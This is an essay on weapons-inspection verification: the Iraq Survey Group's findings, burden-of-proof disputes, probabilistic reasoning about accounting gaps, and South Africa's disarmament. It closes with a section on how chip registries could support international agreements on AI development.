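Unlike the UN inspectors, the Iraq Survey Group (ISG), working after the invasion, could enter buildings without Iraq's permission, question the officials who had run the weapons programmes, and read papers that Iraq had hidden. In its main report, published in October 2004, the ISG judged that Iraq had secretly destroyed almost all of its undeclared weapons in 1991. It found no hidden stockpile. It also found that some Iraqi officials had kept lying about the destruction until several months after the invasion.

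The report offers the closest thing to definitive answers to the questions that UNSCOM and UNMOVIC left open. But the ISG took many of those answers from the UN's own excavations, and many others from people who had lied before.

### The ISG's access and its limits

According to the CIA, the Iraq Survey Group (ISG) had a centre for interrogating detainees and debriefing people who were not in custody, another for translating and digitizing captured documents, and mobile teams that collected papers and equipment. Its witnesses included Tariq Aziz, most of the senior weapons scientists and Saddam Hussein. His subordinates no longer had to fear punishment by his government, but detainees had good reason to play down their own part in events. Investigators acknowledged in *Biological Warfare* (2004), the ISG report's volume on biological weapons, that many of these officials had lied to UNSCOM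 and might have lied to them too, but they thought most were now telling the truth.

Physical evidence was disappearing as the ISG worked. At a looted research centre in Baghdad, investigators found piles of burned documents, vials and electronic media. Some piles still had stirring rods in them, which suggested that someone had destroyed the material systematically. At an intelligence service building outside the city, neighbours said the service had taken everything away just before the war, and looters had stripped what remained.

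Violence also kept the Iraq Survey Group (ISG) from digging up and counting weapon fragments as UNSCOM had done. The ISG stopped visiting sites altogether in November 2004, according to its *Note for the Comprehensive Report With Addendums*. It therefore learned only a little more than UNSCOM about quantities, though it learned much more about who had given orders and why.

### What the ISG confirmed, judged likely and left open

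| | Confirmed | Judged likely | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missiles** | Serial numbers in Iraq's own papers account for nearly all the Scuds | Iraq destroyed almost all its remaining long-range missiles in 1991 | Two Scuds, and the exact number of warheads |
| **Chemical weapons** | Scattered munitions from before 1991 survived | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991 | The VX questions, and whether Iraq meant its later chemical research to support weapons |
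| **Biological weapons** | Remains of about 132 bombs, and of enough containers for 25 warheads | Iraq destroyed the weapons and probably the bulk agent, but had made more anthrax than it declared | Up to 25 bombs, 22 storage tanks, some seed cultures, and how much agent Iraq made and destroyed |

One of the best documents supporting these judgments is a letter from August 1995 by Husam Amin, the head of the Iraqi agency that dealt with inspectors. He wrote it to Saddam's son Qusay, who oversaw the Special Security Organization. Hussein Kamel had just defected, and Amin listed the secrets he might reveal. One was that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in the summer of 1991, not in the autumn of 1990 as it had told the UN. The list included no surviving chemical or biological weapons and no missiles.

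Amin acknowledged writing the letter, and the ISG judged it authentic. He was preparing Qusay for what inspectors might learn, so he had good reason to mention a hidden stockpile if he knew of one. He might not have known everything, but Kamel told Ekéus that same month that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. Their accounts were compatible even though Kamel had defected and Amin was trying to limit the damage from his defection.

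### The Scud papers

The Iraqi papers on the Scuds contained two accounts. One, headed "Declaration", set out what Iraq had told the UN. The other was headed "Facts", and an Iraqi engineer told the Iraq Survey Group that it was the most accurate. It traced 816 of the 819 missiles by serial number and tried to explain the other three.

One of the three was a bookkeeping error that serial numbers helped to expose. A diary recorded that Iraq had used engine 878426 in a flight test on 28 December 1990. But its remains turned up in the debris of the missiles Iraq secretly destroyed in 1991, and tests showed that it had never been fired. According to the papers, another missile's engine had replaced it in the flight test. Someone relying on the diary alone would have counted the wrong missile as used and looked for one that no longer existed.

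The ISG considered the explanations for the other two missiles incomplete. In 1992 someone had seen parts in the debris that might have belonged to those missiles, including a nozzle with a partly illegible number, but nobody could find the parts when the debris was rechecked in 1996. Careless handling of the wreckage could therefore account for both missiles. UNSCOM had also ended with two missiles unaccounted for, so Iraq's private account of its Scuds was about as complete as the inspectors'.

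The ISG also found signs that Iraq had based its declaration of the secret destruction on eyewitness accounts rather than on matching serial numbers. Officials had reportedly interviewed more than 100 soldiers and others who had seen, or claimed to have seen, what happened to the missiles. The ISG thought this method was prone to error and that Iraq should probably not have presented the results as its official position.

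This is a partly innocent explanation for Iraq's changing declarations, which had done much to make UNSCOM suspicious. Honest officials who relied on other people's memories would also have had to keep correcting themselves. But this explanation does not excuse the coached testimony about the launchers, or explain why Iraq reportedly never gave the UN the better account, which it had probably prepared for talks with UNSCOM in early 1998. Perhaps officials did not want to admit that the declared version was wrong.

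Iraq kept a similar internal account, dated December 1997, of its 819 imported warheads. It differs from the declared version by one warhead in three categories and by three in a fourth, but both versions add up to 819. The ISG believed the internal version but could not verify it. Many of the underlying firing records gave no serial numbers, and during the destruction Iraq had lost track of which warheads it had imported and which it had made. The ISG concluded that nobody had ever fully reconciled the warheads.

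### A recount of the biological bombs

UNMOVIC had accounted for 128 of the 157 R-400 bombs that Iraq said it had filled with biological agent. Mahmud Bilal, the scientist who directed the destruction of the chemical and biological munitions, told the ISG that the figure of 157 was wrong. It had come, he said, from the diary of an officer at the Al Aziziyah firing range. He offered a different breakdown of the 200 bombs that Iraq had ordered for biological use:

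| What became of the bombs | Iraq's account in the 1990s | Bilal's account to the ISG |
|---|---|---|
| Filled, secretly destroyed at Al Aziziyah | 157 | 133–134 |
| Empty, destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision at Muthanna | 37 | 60–61 |
| Defective, thrown into a river | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | **200** | **199–201** |

If Bilal was right, most of the 29 missing bombs had never held agent, and UNSCOM had watched Iraq destroy them. His evidence was a videotape of the supervised destruction, which showed 30 bombs with the black stripe that marked the biological version. He believed the rest had also been made for biological use.

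His account is plausible, but it has the same weakness as Iraq's earlier ones, because he could raise one figure to offset lowering another. UNSCOM's records also show 58 bombs destroyed at Muthanna, not 60 or 61. The ISG did not resolve what happened to up to 25 bombs, and thought that any agent in them would have degraded by then. It did not expect to learn more without new documents or testimony, since investigators had already examined all the known physical evidence.

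### Where the anthrax went

Iraq told the UN that it had destroyed all its leftover bulk anthrax at Al Hakam. According to UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's samples from the declared dump site there contained elevated levels of anthrax spores. This supported Iraq's account of the site, but samples from Al Hakam could not show whether Iraq had also dumped anthrax elsewhere.

After the invasion, Rihab Taha, who had run the bacterial weapons programme, told the ISG about another site. In April 1991 her staff had moved some anthrax and botulinum toxin to a bungalow at Radwaniyah, west of Baghdad. They were supposed to take it back to Al Hakam for disposal, but they treated it with chemicals to deactivate it and poured it on the ground near the bungalow. The area was surrounded by Special Republican Guard barracks and within sight of one of Saddam's main palaces. Rod Barton, an Australian microbiologist who took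 part in the interrogations, dated the dumping to July 1991, according to The Washington Times (2005).

Those involved said they kept quiet for twelve years about dumping anthrax beside a palace because they were afraid to tell the government. They also said they thought changing their story would complicate matters with the UN without affecting the material balance.

The Washington Times reported that the account appeared to explain the missing anthrax, the roughly 7,000 litres that UNMOVIC thought Iraq might have made and not declared. The second reason for the silence, that revealing the site would have left the balance unchanged, is evidence against this. If that was true, the anthrax dumped there must already have been part of Iraq's declared total, and it could explain the missing anthrax only if it was additional to that total. Nobody knows how much the staff dumped.

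The ISG did find evidence of additional anthrax. Its *Bulk BW Agents* reports that a former member of the programme said Iraq had used about 550 kilograms of peptone, which it had declared lost, to help make undeclared anthrax. This fits UNSCOM's suspicion that Iraq had invented most of the theft of growth media from the school. Another Iraqi said that production at Al Hakam had continued until the day before the Gulf War began, which would cover the two weeks in January 1991 that UNMOVIC had asked about. A manager at the Baghdad vaccine plant remembered smelling peptone two or three times a week for a year, although Iraq had declared only two months of production there.

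The ISG judged that Iraq had probably failed to declare thousands of litres. However, the claim about the peptone came from one person, and repeated interviews with others who should have known did not confirm it.

Witnesses described other movements that Iraq had never declared. According to one official, a truck carried tanks of botulinum toxin around Baghdad until September or October 1991, although Iraq said it had destroyed the toxin in July. Another witness said that Iraq had destroyed three tons of anthrax at Al Aziziyah. The ISG thought it very unlikely that any of the undeclared anthrax had survived until 2003, but it had no proof that Iraq had destroyed it all.

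The ISG did recover some of the programme's seed cultures, which one official had kept. It also discovered several laboratories run by the intelligence service that neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC had known about. It found no evidence that the laboratories had worked on military weapons, but could not establish what every one of them had done. Coalition forces had also captured two trailers in 2003 that they suspected of being mobile biological plants, but the ISG judged that Iraq had almost certainly built them to make hydrogen.

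### Old chemical munitions

The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had used its network for evading sanctions to buy bulk ingredients for chemical weapons. It could not determine whether Iraq had meant its national chemical research system to support weapons work. It did recover 53 munitions that appeared to date from before the Gulf War.

More chemical munitions turned up over the following years. In 2006 the US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center reported that coalition forces had recovered about 500 munitions containing degraded mustard or sarin. In October 2014 C. J. Chivers reported in the *New York Times* that American troops had found roughly 5,000 chemical warheads, shells and bombs between 2004 and 2011, and that some had injured soldiers who handled them.

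These finds show that Iraq still had some munitions left, but they don't disprove the ISG's judgment that it had destroyed its stockpile. Five thousand munitions would be about 4 per cent of the 127,941 that Iraq declared for January 1991, although some may never have been in that total. Even for munitions that Iraq handed over, its figures had differed from UNSCOM's counts, in one case by 6 per cent. An army with that many munitions can leave thousands behind without any order to keep them if it loses track of a few per cent through miscounting, burial or bombing.

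Many of the chemical shells found after 2003 were corroded and lay in forgotten dumps or among conventional ammunition. An army that planned to use them would have needed to know where they were and keep them in working order. Someone could still have hidden a particular batch on purpose. In early 2005 the ISG expected small numbers of degraded munitions to keep turning up and did not consider them a significant military threat.

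### Why Iraq acted in secret and kept lying

Iraq had more than one motive for its actions between the spring of 1991 and the invasion. According to *Biological Warfare*, the heads of the weapons programmes met in the week after the Security Council adopted resolution 687, bringing inventories of their missiles, weapons and bulk agent. They wrote a paper whose options ranged from declaring everything to hiding everything and relying on the coalition's claim to have bombed it all. Kamel then combined parts of several options.

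UNSCOM had deduced that a committee including Aziz made this decision. The ISG's witnesses said that Saddam set up Aziz's committee only after the IAEA's confrontation with Iraq in late June. They also revealed that Iraq had once had an inventory of the weapons it held at the time of the ceasefire resolution. UNSCOM had spent years trying to reconstruct such an inventory.

Several officials said Iraq had held weapons back for defence. Amer Rashid thought the purpose was to deter the United States, and others mentioned Iran, which they blamed for that spring's Shia uprising. This agrees with what Aziz told Butler. But the officials were largely guessing at the intentions of Kamel, who had died in 1996 and was convenient to blame. Most officials had also expected the inspections to last only a couple of months, so hiding weapons would have seemed less risky than it proved to be.

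There is better evidence that fear of the inspections led to the secret destruction. Multiple senior officials traced the decision to the IAEA's June inspection and the uproar that followed, and Bilal said Iraq had feared another war with the United States. He recalled that Rashid telephoned and ordered him to destroy all the hidden chemical and biological munitions within 48 hours. When Bilal replied that this was impossible, Rashid told him to use the resources of the air force and the missile force. Such haste could explain some of the missing records, even if UNSCOM was right that Iraq also wanted to make the destruction untraceable. The timing is less clear for the biological programme, because Amin said that Kamel had decided to destroy those weapons in April, two months before the IAEA inspection.

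Much of Iraq's lying up to 1995 was meant to protect its expertise and equipment. It kept Al Hakam by presenting it as a civilian plant for animal feed and a bacterial pesticide, which Bilal called a "100% cover story". To protect the plant, Iraq had to lie about what it had made there. Physical evidence supports this explanation. Between 1992 and 1994 Iraq installed larger fermenters at Al Hakam and made a pesticide powder that was too fine for farmers to apply easily but had the right particle size for a biological weapon. Kamel reportedly told weapons scientists in 1993 that their programmes would resume and expand once the inspectors had left. However, the ISG found no evidence that Iraq planned a new biological weapons programme after UNSCOM supervised the destruction of Al Hakam in 1996.

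Fear of Saddam is the most specific explanation for some of the later lies. In 1991 Taha ordered her scientists to sign a document threatening them with execution if they told inspectors about producing agent. The people who dumped anthrax at Radwaniyah then hid what they had done from their own government as well as from the UN. The ISG could not establish how far up the hierarchy the secret had reached. If senior leaders did not know about the site, they could not have declared it even if they had decided to tell the truth.

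Saddam may also have wanted Iran to think that Iraq still had banned weapons. The Iraq Survey Group reported that all senior officials considered Iran the principal enemy in the region, and it judged that Iran was the main reason for Saddam's interest in such weapons. This shows why he might have wanted them again, but it is weaker evidence that he deliberately left the UN's questions unanswered, especially as Iraq was publicly insisting that it had no banned weapons.

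Officials were still hiding records in late 2002. Weeks before UNMOVIC arrived, employees of Amin's agency reportedly received orders to collect every document that showed a discrepancy between the chemical and biological munitions Iraq had produced and those it had used or destroyed. The papers filled 16 boxes, which the intelligence service was to hide or dispose of. The officials may have worried that inspectors would treat any discrepancy as proof of hidden weapons. But UNMOVIC needed these records most, because without them it could not tell a clerical error from a hidden stockpile.

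### How the inspectors' evidence held up

UNSCOM's evidence was generally better at showing that Iraq's account was false than at showing whether weapons remained:

| Kind of evidence | What it suggested in 1998 | What investigators established later |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier serial numbers | Iraq had used or destroyed all but two of its 819 imported Scuds | Iraq's private papers also left two unresolved, and the ISG found no hidden Scuds |
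| Remnants | Iraq had destroyed nearly all its declared special warheads, but at most 60 of its 157 biological bombs could be confirmed | Further digging raised the number of bombs to about 132, and the original total may have been wrong |
| Laboratory traces | Iraq had dumped anthrax at Al Hakam and might have put VX into warheads | Taha described a second anthrax site that Iraq had never declared. The VX dispute remained unsettled |
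| Input ceilings | The missing growth media could have produced up to 26,000 litres of undeclared anthrax | Iraq probably did make thousands of litres more than it declared, but the ISG found none of it left |
| Documents | The air force paper implied that more than 6,000 chemical bombs might be missing | The ISG found no such stockpile. Iraq had compiled useful records that it never gave inspectors |
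| Testimony | Kamel said Iraq had destroyed all its weapons, while officials gave false dates and places for the destruction | Kamel was broadly right about the weapons, and some officials admitted after the invasion that they had lied about the details |

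## Who must prove that nothing is left

The ISG could report that Iraq had no hidden stockpile because American-led forces controlled the country. UNSCOM had to judge while Iraq controlled the evidence, so it mattered a great deal which side an unresolved question would hurt. Under resolution 687, Iraq had to disclose its weapons programmes in full and UNSCOM had to verify the disclosures. If UNSCOM could not verify Iraq's account, sanctions stayed in place.

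### Iraq's demand of August 1998

In August 1998 Iraq tried to reverse this rule. It demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare that Iraq had met all its obligations. UNSCOM refused. In the report that Türk and van Walsum forwarded, it argued that the risk of serious error would be high, because Iraq controlled access to the most important information. Under the rule Iraq wanted, a state could get a clean report by hiding its weapons well and handing over as little as possible.

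UNSCOM also believed that Iraq could still prove its case if it chose to, because Iraq had previously denied having documents that later turned up. At other times Iraq admitted having a document but said it was irrelevant, and UNSCOM replied that inspectors had to decide that.

The best argument on Iraq's side is that a state that has destroyed both its weapons and its records cannot meet UNSCOM's standard even by telling the truth. Iraq also complained that handing over evidence had made its position worse. In its report on chemical weapons, *A Factual Report about the Implementation of Iraq's Obligations Under para (C)*, it said that the chemical file was closed in June 1995 and that UNSCOM reopened it after Iraq handed over its documents that August. UNSCOM named seven open chemical issues in early 1997, and Iraq thought it had settled all but two. In June 1998, UNSCOM gave Iraq a new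 list that included the missing mustard shells, which had not been among the seven.

Iraq's claim that the August 1995 documents matched its declarations was false, since it had made more chemical weapons than it had declared. Its complaint about the mustard shells is fairer because, by its account, since December 1995 UNSCOM had had the inventory that showed the shortage. Iraq said that a truck carrying some of the shells had burned, and that inspectors saw the traces in July 1998. In 2003 it suggested a counting error instead. Iraq could not prove either explanation, though either could be true.

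Iraq's own summary of its chemical and biological munitions did not balance either. It listed 62,500 empty munitions just before the Gulf War but accounted for 63,790, which was 1,290 too many. Its account of filled munitions was 570 short. Iraq attributed the surplus to how it had counted rejects, and the shortage to wartime losses. Officials who wanted only to satisfy inspectors could have adjusted the figures until they matched, as Iraq apparently did with its growth media.

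UNSCOM had the better argument about who should bear the consequences of the doubt. Iraq had created the problem by destroying weapons in secret, against orders, and if a state could escape its obligation by destroying records, others would do the same. But a rule about who must prove something did not help inspectors decide whether Iraq probably still had weapons, because Iraq had failed to comply with the resolution either way.

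### How much a gap proves

An unexplained gap in a state's accounts, like a lie, is weak evidence of hidden weapons if states that had disarmed would often produce one too. Suppose 1,000 states have been ordered to disarm and 300 of them secretly kept some weapons. Before looking at a state's accounts, an inspector would put the chance that it kept weapons at 30 per cent.

The numbers in this example are invented. Of the states that kept weapons, 95 per cent have a gap in their accounts, and the rest have forged accounts that balance. The other 700 states destroyed all of theirs. If they did so without records, 90 per cent of them also have a gap, compared with only 5 per cent if they did so under supervision.

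| | Honest states kept no records | Honest states had supervision |
|---|---|---|
| States that kept weapons and have a gap | 285 | 285 |
| States that destroyed everything and have a gap | 630 | 35 |
| Chance that a state with a gap kept weapons | 285 out of 915, or 31% | 285 out of 320, or 89% |
| Chance that a state without a gap kept weapons | 15 out of 85, or 18% | 15 out of 680, or 2% |

Finding a gap raises the inspector's estimate of the chance that a state is hiding weapons from 30 to 89 per cent if their destruction was supervised, but only to 31 per cent if there are no records. Good records make a gap more suspicious because most honest states can then explain what happened to their weapons. They also make a balanced account more reassuring, lowering the estimate to 2 per cent instead of 18.

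A gap in this example has to be larger than ordinary counting error, because even under supervision few accounts would match exactly.

Many gaps with the same cause are weaker evidence than the same number of independent gaps. Ten independent gaps in the accounts of a state without records would raise the estimate to about 42 per cent. Iraq's gaps were not independent, because many of them had the same cause. A state that kept no records of what it destroyed would have gaps for rockets, bombs and propellant alike.

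UNSCOM could reply that Iraq's lack of records was deliberate, because a state that plans to keep some weapons has more reason to destroy the rest in secret. Suppose that 90 per cent of states keeping some weapons would do so, compared with 30 per cent of states giving up everything. Learning of the secret destruction should then raise an inspector's estimate of the chance that the state kept weapons from 30 to 56 per cent. The inspector should make this increase only once. The first gap would raise the estimate only to 58 per cent, because the inspector already expected to find gaps after a secret destruction.

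Iraq refused to hand over the air force paper after inspectors had seen it. Lost records cannot explain a refusal like this, although a state might be protecting other secrets.

Even good verification can leave inspectors unsure what a gap means. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* presents a simple model in which a better system can produce more ambiguous evidence. Inspectors have more reason to trust suspicious evidence from a reliable system, but also more reason to doubt that the other side would have risked cheating.

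In the example above, if supervision deterred all but 50 of the 1,000 states from keeping weapons, about 48 cheats and about 48 honest states would have gaps. The chance that a state with a gap had kept weapons would then be 50 per cent, not 89. The evidence would be as ambiguous as possible, but the number of states with hidden weapons would have fallen from 300 to 50.

### Counting weapons or judging capability

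The former inspector Scott Ritter proposed no longer trying to close every gap. He had resigned in 1998, accusing Kofi Annan and American officials of undercutting efforts to disarm Iraq (Crossette, 2000, *U.S. Monitor Now Argues Iraq Has Little to Hide*).

In *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*, Ritter (2000) distinguished quantitative disarmament, which means accounting for every weapon, component and bit of related material, from qualitative disarmament, which means eliminating any "meaningful, viable capability" to produce or use the weapons. He thought resolution 687 had locked UNSCOM into the quantitative standard, because anything less than 100 per cent ruled out a finding of compliance. He wrote that inspectors using the qualitative standard could have concluded as early as 1997 that Iraq had disarmed.

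He began his argument about chemical weapons with the worst case. An UNSCOM working paper of January 1998 had listed ways for Iraq to hide a production capability. Iraq could bury the ingredients or spread them through its chemical industry, install the equipment in civilian plants, and microfilm the necessary documents to fit in one briefcase. But the paper also noted that the equipment became a weapons plant only when someone assembled the right pieces in a particular way.

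Ritter reasoned that inspectors would recognise such an arrangement, and that Iraq could not easily hide the several hundred tons of ingredients it would need for a useful production run. Inspectors therefore did not have to find every hidden pump or pipe, as long as they kept watching the places where Iraq could use them.

He also judged the missing weapons by what an army could do with them. A chemical artillery attack needs thousands of shells, so he thought a few hundred mustard shells had little military value. He quoted a statement in the same UNSCOM paper that no weapons could remain from the mid-1980s because the quality of Iraq's early production was poor. If so, many of the 6,000 bombs in the air force document would have been useless even if Iraq still had them. This argument is more convincing for nerve agent than for mustard, which inspectors found almost pure after many years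 in shells.

For biological weapons, Ritter relied on monitoring results. UNSCOM's biologists had repeatedly searched dozens of vaccine plants, laboratories, breweries and other sites and found no meaningful violation. In September 1998 a surprise inspection exposed a "Biological Activities Staff" in the Special Security Organization. Ritter wrote that its job was to test food and other items for Saddam Hussein and senior officials.

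Ritter wanted the Security Council to replace resolutions 687 and 1284 with qualitative benchmarks. Inspectors would return to monitor Iraq indefinitely but stay away from presidential and security sites. The Council would lift sanctions once the inspectors had verified that Iraq met the benchmarks. After talking to Iraqi officials, Ritter thought Iraq would almost certainly agree.

The United States and Britain still insisted that Iraq prove it had eliminated its weapons before sanctions could end, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN's resolution to inspect Iraqi weapons seen as futile*. Butler also disagreed with Ritter. According to Ritter, Butler and Ekéus feared that Iraq could quickly resume making chemical and biological agents if it had kept everything that some in UNSCOM thought it might have. Ritter replied that the CIA had seen no sign of this, but acknowledged that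 intelligence agencies had missed Iraqi programmes before.

UNSCOM's deeper objection, in its 1999 report, was that the unanswered questions directly affected how far anyone could trust future monitoring. Inspectors who do not know what a state has learned to make may not recognise the steps it still needs to take. Iraq, for example, had passed off Al Hakam as a civilian plant for years.

The qualitative standard would also have given the two sides something new to argue about. They could agree on what it meant to account for 550 shells, but they might never have agreed on what made a capability "meaningful", because shells that are too few for a battle could still kill many people in a crowded city.

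Ritter's funding was a reason to check his claims carefully. Arms Control Today's *Former Weapons Inspector Returns to Iraq* (2000) reported that an Iraqi-American businessman was financing Ritter's documentary about Iraq with a $400,000 line of credit. Ritter said he had complete control over the film. The funding does not refute his argument, and the ISG's findings later supported his view that Iraq had no significant stocks.

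He acknowledged that his proposal still depended on having inspectors in the country. UNMOVIC caught the Al Samoud 2 missile within months of returning, but Iraq had developed it while inspectors were away.

### Why an unarmed state might refuse inspections

An unarmed state might refuse even perfectly accurate inspections that cost almost nothing. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) shows why, using game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. Many people, however, assumed that Iraq would have cooperated fully if it had nothing to hide.

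In their model, a small power decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who would reveal whether it is armed. Finally, a big power decides whether to attack.

The small power does not know what kind of leader it faces. A dove will normally hold back and a hawk will normally attack, whatever the inspectors find. An opportunist will attack a state it knows is unarmed, but not one it knows is armed, unless it believes the state's leader is "crazy" enough to share the weapons with terrorists.

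Suppose the big power has ten possible leaders, of whom five are doves, four are opportunists and one is a hawk. If an unarmed state lets inspectors prove it is unarmed, the hawk and all four opportunists would attack it. If it refuses inspections, and the doubt deters three of the opportunists, only two of the ten leaders would attack. The unarmed state is therefore safer if it keeps the inspectors out.

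An armed state may refuse as well, because revealing its weapons could convince the big power that its leader is crazy. In one possible outcome of the model, armed and unarmed states all refuse, so the big power learns nothing from a refusal. If it thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the state was armed, it should still think so after a refusal.

This doubt can benefit the big power too. A small power has a stronger reason to arm itself if inspections would reveal that it was unarmed. In the cases Baliga and Sjöström concentrate on, it always tries to acquire weapons when everyone will learn the result, but may not try when it can rely on doubt for protection. But the doubt deters attackers only if some of the states that refuse inspections might be armed, and a big power that has to guess will sometimes guess wrong. If weapons are so expensive that the small power would stay unarmed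 anyway, the big power gains nothing by tolerating the doubt.

The model fits Iraq only partly. Baliga and Sjöström cite research reporting that Saddam told his inner circle Iraq had no such weapons, but refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. Yet Iraq publicly insisted that it had disarmed, and it let inspectors in for most of the 1990s. The United States justified its invasion by claiming that Iraq was armed, whereas the model's opportunist attacks states because they are unarmed. Saddam may have seen Iran as that kind of opportunist, but the evidence about his motives is mixed.

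The model also leaves out the risk that information from inspections could help an enemy find Saddam. According to Ritter, the December 1998 air strikes made extensive use of information from UNSCOM inspections to target presidential palaces and security sites.

### South Africa's dismantled bombs

Harris writes in *South Africa, Nuclear Weapons and Secrecy* that people often cited South Africa as a model of disarmament in the debate over Iraq. Yet South Africa had also dismantled its weapons in secret before declaring them. By February 1990, when President F. W. de Klerk ordered an end to the programme, the country had built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh. By early September 1991, the state arms company had melted down the highly enriched uranium from the bombs and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had produced it.

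Ten days later South Africa signed an agreement to let the IAEA inspect its nuclear material. It declared the uranium but did not reveal the bombs until 24 March 1993. Waldo Stumpf, the corporation's head, said the government had feared that announcing them earlier would lead to confrontational inspections like those in Iraq, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. IAEA inspectors already suspected a weapons programme. One recalled in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview series by the American government laboratory PNNL, that South Africa had a larger stock of highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could explain.

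South Africa had destroyed evidence too. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), de Klerk gave the order to destroy the weapons documents a week before his announcement, and officials finished destroying them the day before he spoke. Even so, that September the IAEA concluded that its findings were consistent with the programme South Africa had declared.

The inspectors first had to establish how much highly enriched uranium South Africa had made. An enrichment plant divides natural uranium into a small amount rich in uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, and a much larger amount that contains little of it. The uranium-235 that enters the plant should equal what comes out plus any losses, but in the inspectors' initial calculation the two amounts did not match.

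The problem was partly the waste. Stumpf (1995) explained that more than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium together held far more uranium-235 than the highly enriched product, and nobody had measured them accurately. A small percentage error in the cylinders could therefore look like a large amount of missing bomb material.

The inspectors narrowed the gap by working through thousands of operating records and reconstructing 15 years of production with hand calculators. The records survived only because staff had kept them against the rules. Laboratories in several countries tested samples of the ink and paper and confirmed their age. The remaining discrepancy was within the uncertainty the IAEA considered normal for such records.

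Inspectors also checked what had happened to the bombs. They compared the corporation's records of the uranium it had supplied with the arms company's records of what it had returned. South Africa had kept some of the bombs' other components and the logbooks describing how it had built each device, so inspectors could match the numbers on the parts to the logs. Two inspectors spent about four days in a vault checking these papers.

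Some gaps remained. South Africa had no records of the natural and depleted uranium it had used in experimental devices, or of how it had dismantled the non-nuclear parts of its first bomb. The IAEA was also still working to resolve a discrepancy at a larger plant that made low-enriched uranium for power stations (Heinonen 2014, *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*).

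The IAEA did not treat these gaps as signs of hidden bombs. South Africa had invited inspectors to go "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason", and one of them recalled that this openness made it easier to accept what they could not resolve. The IAEA reported that it had found "no indication" that sensitive weapons components remained in usable form. South Africa met this standard after inspectors had tested its account, whereas Iraq demanded a similar standard in 1998 to replace its duty to give a verifiable account.

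South Africa and Iraq differed in more than cooperation. South Africa still had the uranium, because melting the bomb parts had destroyed their shape but not the material. Inspectors could measure the uranium and compare it with what the plant could have produced. Iraq had no comparable material left from the anthrax it had poured away. South Africa also had seven devices to explain, while Iraq had declared more than 127,000 chemical and biological munitions.

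The two governments also had different incentives. Stumpf wrote that the military threat to South Africa had receded by the end of the 1980s, and that political reform had made joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty worthwhile. The treaty did not require South Africa to reveal its past weapons, whereas Iraq's secret destruction was a violation that it had reason to hide. Iraq could also doubt that a full confession would end sanctions. Despite South Africa's advantages, Stumpf complained of unnecessary international pressure during the 21-month investigation and thought it could have derailed the process under other circumstances.

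South Africa's records were also a risk, because anyone who wanted to rebuild the bombs could have used them. The IAEA recommended that South Africa keep the remaining archive for three months in case of further questions and then destroy it. Inspectors later went with truckloads of papers to the desert and watched the papers burn. One inspector acknowledged that nobody could guarantee that no copies survived.

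## The records an AI chip account could rest on

The IAEA could check South Africa's account because the enrichment plant's operating records had survived and inspectors could still measure the uranium. An agreement limiting AI chips would need a chip account, a verifiable record of how many chips each party holds, where they are and what happened to the rest. Much of this information already exists, since every chip passes through several companies before it reaches a data centre. But those companies keep records for their own business, and international inspectors have no right to see them.

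### Proposals for a chip account

An appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) contains an early design for chip records. Under its hypothetical treaty, each state would tell an international organisation about its advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, giving every chip's location, specifications and unique identifier. States could keep data-centre chips only at production sites, data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, except for limited time in transit.

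Inspectors would choose identifiers at random from the list and ask to see those chips. If a state listed 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them were missing, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. Sampling tests whether the list is correct with little effort, but it can't find chips that were never listed. To find those, Baker also proposes searching for unlisted chips, monitoring what chip factories buy, and checking what leaves them.

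Baker had good reason to add these, because nuclear inspectors who focused on declared facilities had repeatedly missed secret ones. The IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries, and in three of them it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies. Baker wanted his design to show that inspectors could verify a chip account with methods much like those they had already used, and he wrote that it was not a policy suggestion.

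In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) proposed a similar registry, with cameras in data centres and inspections of random samples. They preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because chips are easy to hide among other computers and developers may learn to train one model across many sites. They expected new chips to be easier to track than existing ones, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, while millions of chips already existed and they knew of no central record.

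*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip registry to nuclear material accounting and rates the registry feasible in the near term. Chips are easier to account for in one respect, because inspectors can count them instead of measuring them, as they had to with South Africa's uranium.

Two reports from 2025 cover more than the chip account. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues treat hidden chips as one of four problems for inspectors, who must also check what declared chips are doing. They propose six largely independent kinds of verification, including security features in the chips, devices attached to them, interviews and whistleblower programmes. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious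 effort.

The most specific provisions are in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers want to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measure computing power in H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Their main rules on chips are:

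- States would keep every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor.
- Within 120 days, each state would submit a register of these chips with their location, type, quantity and, "where available", serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days.
- A state would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the treaty's technical body would have to approve the move.
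- Inspectors would follow new chips from fabrication until someone installed them in a declared facility.
- Broken or surplus chips would count as working ones until the technical body had arranged to certify their destruction.

The register is due long before anyone could check that it was complete. Scher and Abecassis's group expects authorities to find sites with more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and those with more than 1,000 by the tenth day. Finding all the groups of 16 to 100 could take two years.

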